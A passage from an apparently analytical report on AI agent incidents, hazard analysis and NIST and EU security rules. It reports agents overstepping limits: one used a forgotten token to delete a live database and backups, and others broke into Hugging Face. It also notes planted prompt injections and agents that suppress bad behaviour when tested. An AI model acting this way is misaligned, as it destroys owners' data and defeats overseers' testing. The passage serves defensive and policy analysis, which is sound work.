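The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. The agent might delete a live volume because it had inferred from its task that everything in reach belonged to staging, and the API neither asked for confirmation nor mentioned that the database was in use. Crane's staff might leave a powerful token in a file because they hadn't been told it was powerful. The delay was missing because Railway had built the API for scripts, whose writers had decided beforehand what to delete. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses losses caused by AI from an insurer's standpoint, also finds that control failed at several layers, and names the broad token and the storage design that let one command reach both data and backups.

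Hazards are much easier to find after an accident, so this analysis doesn't prove that an STPA team would have found them in March. It does lead to different remedies than a threat model would. Crane demanded five changes: confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, narrower tokens, backups stored elsewhere, published recovery times, and enforcement outside the model's instructions. A threat modeller would readily propose the first two and the last. Backups and recovery times come up more naturally for someone who starts by considering what happens at the rental counter on a Saturday morning.

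### Applying accident analysis to agents

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that overlaps with a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, she agrees, and the agent's notification email tells her colleagues about the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and the user agreed only to the new meeting time.

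Doshi and colleagues list the people affected, including those who never use the agent, and what each of them values. A loss is harm to something they value. The user values privacy, for example, so a leak is a loss, and so is a late notification, because her colleagues value prompt news of changes. The researchers turn each loss into a requirement and then into a rule that software can check. The agent must keep anything private to an event's attendees out of emails to other people, and it must follow every change to an event directly with one email to each person invited.

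The second rule is unusual among agent defences because it makes an action compulsory. A policy engine like Google's checks only the actions that an agent attempts, so it wouldn't catch an agent that moved a meeting and told nobody. Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule, which block an action, require it, allow it or ask the user to confirm it. They modelled the design in Alloy, a language for checking logical specifications. The checker soon found sequences of steps that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were applied, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. Alloy checks every sequence up to a set length, and the team had yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The rules also need accurate labels for what is private, and Doshi and colleagues want the servers that supply tools to provide them.

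Other researchers apply STPA to the larger danger that people lose control of advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that an AI system may work exactly as its training intended and still contribute to a loss. Constraints meant to prevent loss of control tend to be vague. One in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times. This is sensible, but it doesn't give a programmer a specific rule to enforce. The calendar rules can be enforced largely because the agent has three tools and one job.

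### Adding the attacker back

William Young and Leveson extended STPA to security in 2013, under the name STPA-Sec. Engineers keep the losses, the hazards and the control structure, and add deliberate causes when they work out why an unsafe action might occur. They don't need to settle at the start whether a failure belongs to safety or security, the question that made several of Microsoft's entries hard to place. The deletion at PocketOS could have come about in at least four ways, and the same protections cover them unequally:

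| Cause of the same deletion | Does an injection classifier help? | Does a 48-hour delay help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakes live storage for staging | No | Yes |
| A planted line in an error message directs the agent to reset the volume | Sometimes | Yes |
| Someone relabels the live volume so that it looks like staging | Probably not | Yes |
| A thief copies the token and sends the command | No | Only if the owner notices in time |

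The last row shows what the security analysis adds. A delay protects almost completely against an accident, because rental firms without bookings will complain long before two days have passed. But a thief can delete the data at the start of a long holiday, or use the same token to remove whatever would have raised the alarm. To protect against theft, Railway would also have to notify the owner by a route that the token can't alter. Considering only accidents would give no reason to add that requirement.

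*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) covers both kinds of cause in one analysis. It applies STPA to a tool in which a language model helps engineers carry out STPA. The hazards it lists include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved, neither of which needs an attacker, as well as a system description that an attacker has tampered with to steer the analysis.

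### How often an attacker is involved

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that researchers have written extensively about attacks on AI agents, but that relatively few operational incidents have been documented. Two catalogues from 2026 classify the known incidents and differ on how many involved an attacker.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 in which they could verify the report and the agent's own action caused the harm. Of these, 72 involved real damage outside a test. Sixty-two of the 72 had no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a drastic step without a check that people would have required (21). Among 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, 88 had an attacker and 76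 were prompt injections. Language models labelled the reports, and a second check by another model agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of the 72 reports of real damage.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found a much more even split in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Of its 487 records, 184 involved real harm, of which 92 were attacks in the wild and 87 had no adversary. That total includes systems such as self-driving vehicles. Generative systems that took the action themselves caused real harm in 81 records. Adding up the categories for these gives 44 attacks in the wild and 34 cases without an adversary.

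| | Wang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with real harm | 72 | 81 (generative systems that acted) |
| Without an attacker | 62 (86 per cent) | 34 (42 per cent) |

Some of the gap comes from what each team counted. Wang and colleagues put ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group and left out agents whose owners were malicious, whereas Kumar's catalogue has a category for misuse. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. They also warn that their counts depend on who publishes, and one website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main group. Neither catalogue yields a rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Both support the more modest conclusion that accidents make up a substantial share of the real harm, while tests concentrate on attacks. All 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent,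 which Kumar and colleagues examined, involve an attacker.

Evidence from inside companies is limited. Shah and Flynn (2026) report in *Securing the future of AI agents* that most of the events Google DeepMind flagged while monitoring a million coding-agent tasks showed no adversarial intent and often came from misinterpretation or overeagerness to meet a user's goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also acted without direction from an outside attacker. Their behaviour fits Google's definition of rogue actions and two of Microsoft's entries, one on insufficient isolation and one on agents that put an objective ahead of safety.

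Wang's team also tested whether the causes named in the reports were real. They built 108 replicas of 96 incidents, nearly all with a matched control that lacked only the alleged cause, and ran five current models on both. The models repeated the harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent in the controls. In the replica of the Replit case, the software's tests used the live database, so an agent that ran them to check its work wiped the records. The models wiped them in about half the runs. The records survived all 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database.

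In these tests, replicas of accidents with no attacker produced more harm than replicas of prompt injection for all five models. When other attacks, such as malicious packages and tools, were also counted, attacks did more harm than accidents for three of the five.

The researchers then used software to follow each tool's output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would erase the production database. Harm fell for every model, to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83 and 98 per cent. Missing information explains much of the failure, as the control structure at PocketOS suggests. But such warnings can only cover hazards that somebody already knows about.

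### What each method takes for granted

A security engineer can object that past accidents are a poor guide to future attacks. Every Railway customer was exposed to the immediate deletion before April 2026, and an accident revealed the weakness at one of them. An attacker with enough stolen tokens could have exploited it against many customers in a day. The catalogues also don't show such differences in scale, since Kumar and colleagues give each campaign one record, however many victims it had.

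She can add that accident analysts assume they know the control structure. Before the deletion, PocketOS's staff would have drawn an agent connected to staging but not to the live storage, because nobody knew that the token gave access to both. A tester playing the attacker would have searched the files for credentials and tried each one, as real intruders do. *RL-STPA* acknowledges the related problem that its steps fit engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network.

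The accident analyst has a good answer to part of this. The rule that no single command may remove both the data and every restorable copy is derived from the loss, so it applies whichever route the command takes, even one missing from the diagram. STPA is itself a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* points out, although it assumes bad conditions, not someone trying to create them. The PocketOS agent behaved much like the tester when it met an obstacle, searched the files and used what it found. Engineers who want to foresee accidents with agents therefore have reason to search as an attacker would.

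The objection that these methods take too much work is harder to answer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls them rigorous but labour-intensive. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to do some of the work and reports high accuracy on real analyses. That saves time, but engineers then rely on a model to find the ways models go wrong. An agent that gains a tool every week would also need a new analysis each time. Doshi and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by considering only agents with a narrow job, which excludes a programming agent like Cursor.

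A company the size of PocketOS is unlikely to carry out a hazard analysis, whereas people without special training can work through the STRIDE checklist in an afternoon. Railway is better placed to pay for a hazard analysis, because one study of its delete command would protect every customer. The eventual repair was small, and by 1 May Railway had extended its dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to deletions made through the API (Railway, 2026).

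## Fitting agents into existing security rules: NIST controls and European law

Most companies choose their security protections from lists written by a government or industry body, and auditors then check each company against its list. The best-known list in the United States is SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies have to use it, and many private companies do so by choice or because a contract requires it. Two European Union laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, cover some agents but not others.

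### NIST's unfinished work on agents

An overlay adapts NIST's control catalogue to a particular kind of system. It selects the controls that matter, adds any that the standard selections omit and fills in details such as how often to review an account. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and planned to release the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an outline for predictive AI, which might be used to score loan applications. The project page, last updated on 20 October, lists no draft for agents.

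That update mainly changed the project's name. An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so "SI agents" in recent NIST documents means AI agents.

In February 2026 NIST started a broader programme, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which covers voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent identity and security testing. It sets no rules for companies. NIST had already asked the public in January how to secure agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed the more than 80 substantive replies. It notes that NIST asked about models that do harm through misaligned objectives without anyone having tampered with them, a case missing from Microsoft's taxonomy. NIST's own report on the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the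 Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

| NIST's work | Intended result | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control overlays | Selections of SP 800-53 controls for agents | No agent draft listed |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary guidelines, protocols and research | Under way since February |
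| Request for information | Evidence for later guidelines | Summary published |
| Agent identity project | A practice guide with worked examples | Ten principles published in October, guide still to come |
| Incident practices, with two other agencies | Ten voluntary practices | Version 1.0 published in October |

### Least privilege in the catalogue and in an agent

NIST control AC-6 requires an organisation to give users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An agent is such a process, so the control already applies to it.

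The word "tasks" is hard to apply to agents. An administrator can list a payroll clerk's tasks because they rarely change, but a general-purpose agent gets a new task with every request. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need.

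Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. AC-6 has a basic requirement and ten optional enhancements, and several of them translate well:

| Part of AC-6 | For an employee | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | A clerk can pay invoices but can't change salaries | A token covers one payment, to one supplier, up to the invoiced amount |
| Review of privileges, AC-6(7) | Managers check access lists at set intervals | Reviewers check the rules that issue tokens, because each token may last only minutes |
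| Privilege levels for code, AC-6(8) | Specified software can't run with more access than the person running it | The agent can't make a payment that the employee who asked for it couldn't make |
| Logging of privileged functions, AC-6(9) | The log shows who used special powers | The log shows both the agent and the employee |

AC-6(8) would have stopped Hardy's compiler from overwriting the billing file. NIST's three standard control baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, all omit it, and the low baseline omits AC-6 altogether. An overlay for agents could add both in a few lines.

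Some of the technology for narrow tokens already exists. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a token describe a specific permission in detail. It also points to Transaction Tokens, a proposed way to pass the limits on when one agent hands work to another. Many companies still give agents long-lived keys, which are quicker to set up.

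A narrow token doesn't limit what else an agent can find. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still exploit a vulnerability or pick up a forgotten credential, as the PocketOS agent did. An auditor who checked only the permissions PocketOS meant to give its agent would have missed the token in the unrelated file. AC-6 mostly concerns the account when the user is an employee, but when the user is an agent, the company also has to search for every credential within its reach, because an agent may try one that a sensible colleague would leave alone.

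AC-6 also doesn't govern what the agent does with access it needs. The payments agent could pay the right supplier the right amount for goods that never arrived. A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions control an agent's "reach" but not how the agent uses them.

### Principles for agent identity

NIST's identity project drew more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Developers should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. Products such as Google Cloud's and Microsoft's already do some of this, but NIST acknowledges that current technology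 doesn't fully meet every principle.

The concept paper limited the project's first phase to agents inside organisations, where the owner can control both the agent and the systems it uses. An online shop visited by a stranger's agent is a harder case. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that bot-detection systems exist mainly to block automation, so they can't confirm that a customer has authorised a particular program to buy something. Bot detection therefore hinders legitimate agents, and tightening it would make the problem worse.

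### When the agent is the source of the incident

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", or that violates security law or policy. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST this definition didn't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), introduced the control incident as a category separate from the cybersecurity incident. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The agent is the source of the incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident the computer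 system or its information is the target. The harm needn't involve computers, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised movements of machinery.

The definition excludes prompt injection. The agencies treat an agent that follows an attacker's text as instructed, so the attack is the primary cause. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* puts it, what matters is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Earlier cases would divide roughly like this:

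| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a flaw like EchoLeak | Yes | No, because the attacker instructed the agent |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, for Hugging Face | Yes |
| The PocketOS agent deletes the live database | Arguable, because the token was valid | Probably, because the task concerned staging |
| An agent emails the wrong Mike | Possibly, if the update was confidential | Probably not, because it was trying to follow the instruction |

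The new category covers accidents that a security team might otherwise close because it found no intruder. But the category depends on the cause, so an operator who finds a deleted database can't tell whether to follow the practices for control incidents until someone has checked whether the agent read a planted instruction. The ten practices are also voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say deployers may use them too.

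In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objected that NIST's practices leave victims exposed. The practices do include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but victims still depend on the agent's operator to do either.

### What European law requires, and of which agents

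The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market and that connect to a device or network. It also covers a product's cloud service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. The Act would therefore normally cover a programming agent that customers install, such as Cursor, and a browser with a built-in agent. Browsers are on the Act's list of important products, some of which need an outside assessment before sale. The Act generally does not cover an agent that people use only through a website, or one that a company builds for its own staff.

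Makers of covered products will have to base their designs on a risk assessment, choose secure default settings and ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They will then have to fix vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. Reporting rules already apply, since September 2026. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

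A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Microsoft said that nobody had used EchoLeak in the wild, so a similar discovery today wouldn't trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. An accident like PocketOS's wouldn't either, but makers must separately report severe incidents that affect a product's security, even if no attacker was involved.

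The AI Act's duties depend on how people use a system, not on how independently it acts. Articles 14 and 15 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to hire or dismiss staff and those that assess people's creditworthiness. Microsoft's hypothetical personnel agent would be high-risk, but an email assistant or a programming agent normally would not, even if it could delete a company's database. An agent used in recruitment might also not be high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural job, such as sorting incoming documents, and doesn't profile anyone.

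Article 14 requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by understanding its limits, overriding or reversing its output, and stopping it. In Microsoft's scenario the agent dismissed the employee without consulting the manager, so the supplier would need to add a point at which the manager could refuse. Article 14 also covers people's tendency to trust automated output too readily, but it sets no test for whether an approval step overcomes this. NIST's post mentions having the user approve a whole plan at the start as one way to reduce approval fatigue.

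Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It covers both a system's own errors and outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour, so a supplier has to deal with both, whether Microsoft would class them as safety or security failures. The attacks it lists include inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection fits that description, though Article 15 doesn't name it.

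An amending law of 2026, the digital omnibus, postponed both articles:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 15 for listed high-risk uses, such as employment (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 15 for AI in products already under EU safety law (previously 2 August 2027) |

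A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements is presumed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. European lawmakers thus accepted general product-security rules as sufficient for that part, but wrote new rules for oversight and accuracy.

### The voluntary lists

Engineers who need guidance before any of this takes effect mostly turn to voluntary lists. OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025, and Microsoft has mapped the features of Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, to the ten risks. The mapping helps customers find the setting that addresses each risk, but it isn't independent evidence that the settings work, because Microsoft is describing its own product.

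Much of the content of these lists overlaps:

| OWASP risk | Closest entry in Microsoft's taxonomy | Closest official rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and privilege abuse | Incorrect permissions | AC-6, least privilege |
| Agent goal hijack | Goal hijacking | SI-10, checking of inputs |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Agentic supply chain compromise | SP 800-53's supply chain controls |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Human-in-the-loop bypass | Article 14 of the AI Act |

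A company can use such a table to reuse the same evidence for several frameworks. For example, a test showing that an agent can't exceed its user's permissions could be used for OWASP's list, AC-6 and the relevant questions in Google's self-assessment for agents. The table is less helpful for deciding whether the agent is safe enough, and Microsoft advises against using its taxonomy as a compliance checklist.

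CISA's secure-by-design guidance calls on software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to configure products safely. For Railway, that would mean issuing narrow tokens by default, so that Crane would not have had to discover what a broad token could do. This partly addresses Shostack's complaint that Google's paper left unclear what the customer had to do, although following CISA's guidance is voluntary.

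### Controls that assume repeatable behaviour

Auditors normally test a control by trying it. One trial is good evidence of how a policy engine behaves but much weaker evidence of how an agent does, because an agent can produce different outputs from the same inputs, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) observes.

Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 2 per cent of runs. An auditor who tries 25 times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no violation (0.98²⁵) and might record that the control works. The auditor would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about 3,000 runs without a failure for the lower figure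 and about 300,000 for the higher one. These figures hold only if the test runs resemble real use.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, warned NIST that an agent that can detect test conditions could suppress bad behaviour during a red-team exercise and resume it afterwards. More runs wouldn't help, because the agent could suppress the behaviour in each one.

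The usual answer is to audit a deterministic layer outside the model, which an auditor can test in the ordinary way. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others urged NIST to require at least one. This works for the payments agent, whose limit is a number. It works less well for Chrome's agent, because a model decides which clicks count as purchases, and auditors have to sample its decisions as they would any other model's.

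### What counts as a fix

SP 800-53 already has a control against injection, SI-10(6), which requires organisations to prevent untrusted data from being injected into commands. Its explanation suggests parameterised interfaces, the standard defence against SQL injection. An agent's developer can apply the control to the database behind the agent but not to the prompt, because nobody has invented an equivalent defence for prompts. AC-6, by contrast, only needs to be reinterpreted to cover agents.

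The same gap affects the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow planted text is such a susceptibility, and it is well known in the industry. A strict reading of the Act's ban on shipping products with known exploitable vulnerabilities would keep every agent that reads strangers' email off the European market.

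Regulators are unlikely to read it that way, because the ban applies on the basis of the maker's risk assessment and only where applicable. A more workable reading treats the route to harm as the vulnerability. With EchoLeak, Microsoft could close the path the application used to send data out, which made customers safer even though the model could still be misled. This reading also suits a developer who rents a model from another company and can't retrain it.

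However, if each route gets its own number and its own fix, a product can have a spotless repair record while the cause of all the routes remains. ReLeak found three more routes out of Copilot the year after EchoLeak. A maker could fix every reported route on time and learn little about how many were left.

### Audits and model updates

An audit describes a system as it was on a particular date. SP 800-53 requires organisations to analyse the security effects of a change before making it, but a developer who uses another company's model may neither know about an update beforehand nor be able to predict its effects. Gemini 2.5 resisted most of the attack prompts that had worked on Gemini 2.0, so an audit of the older version would not have described the newer one accurately.

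The AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially, except for changes that the supplier planned in the original assessment. A supplier might therefore declare in that assessment that it will update the model every three months. This meets the formal requirement, but nobody can know in advance how the next model will respond to an attack or an ambiguous request.

Developers can reduce the problem by staying on a fixed version of a model and repeating their tests before they switch. Parts outside the model, such as the gateway and the rules for issuing tokens, don't need a full new audit each time the model changes. An agent whose safety depends on those parts is therefore cheaper to keep certified than one that depends on the model behaving well, so companies have a commercial reason to build agents the way security engineers recommend.

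### Extending the old rules or writing new ones

The most common request in the replies to NIST, made by Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations, was to extend existing frameworks instead of creating a parallel one. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote that controls specific to AI must add to foundational security and not replace it. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security. These organisations have an interest in the outcome, since many of the companies involved already comply with the existing frameworks and would have to pay to comply with a second set.

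Their case rests on more than self-interest. The first of the ten incident practices lists ten technical measures for containing agents. Eight cite an existing part of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and a ninth cites NIST's guide to incident response. Only the remaining measure, giving agents clear instructions about the scope of their task, has no precedent. If measures written for the most capable agents fit existing categories this well, a separate catalogue would mostly repeat those categories.

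People who want separate rules usually worry about harm that involves no security breach. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), from a little-known group, argues that a technically secure agent can still do catastrophic harm through its behaviour, and that NIST should treat behavioural safety as a separate domain. The argument is also plausible for less severe harm. Microsoft's hypothetical scheduling agent, which gave staff outside the United States the worst meeting times, would pass every control in SP 800-53. NIST's planned overlays wouldn't change that, because they aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users.

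Supporters of overlays could reply that employment law should deal with unfair schedules, and that a security catalogue shouldn't try to cover everything an agent might do wrong. That is reasonable for harms that another law already covers, but less convincing for PocketOS, where the loss was one of availability and the existing definition of an incident still fitted badly. Microsoft argued for both extending the frameworks and updating that definition, and the two positions are compatible. The controls that limit an agent's reach carry over with modest changes, but the definitions of an incident and a vulnerability, and the methods for testing compliance, need new work.

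Overlays also help only once someone publishes them. Sixteen months after the concept paper, a company applying SP 800-53 to an agent still has to interpret each control itself, and two companies may interpret AC-6 very differently.

Whatever NIST publishes may bind companies more than its voluntary status suggests. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use such standards as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers to require them. They see little danger at present that one company will dictate the rules, because the replies came from firms at many layers of the market. They are more concerned about agent identity, because the design NIST chooses could become the default that every other firm has to build against. The App Association, which represents smaller developers, asked NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud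 company. If it does, a firm the size of PocketOS might be unable to buy insurance without adopting an identity system designed for companies thousands of times larger.
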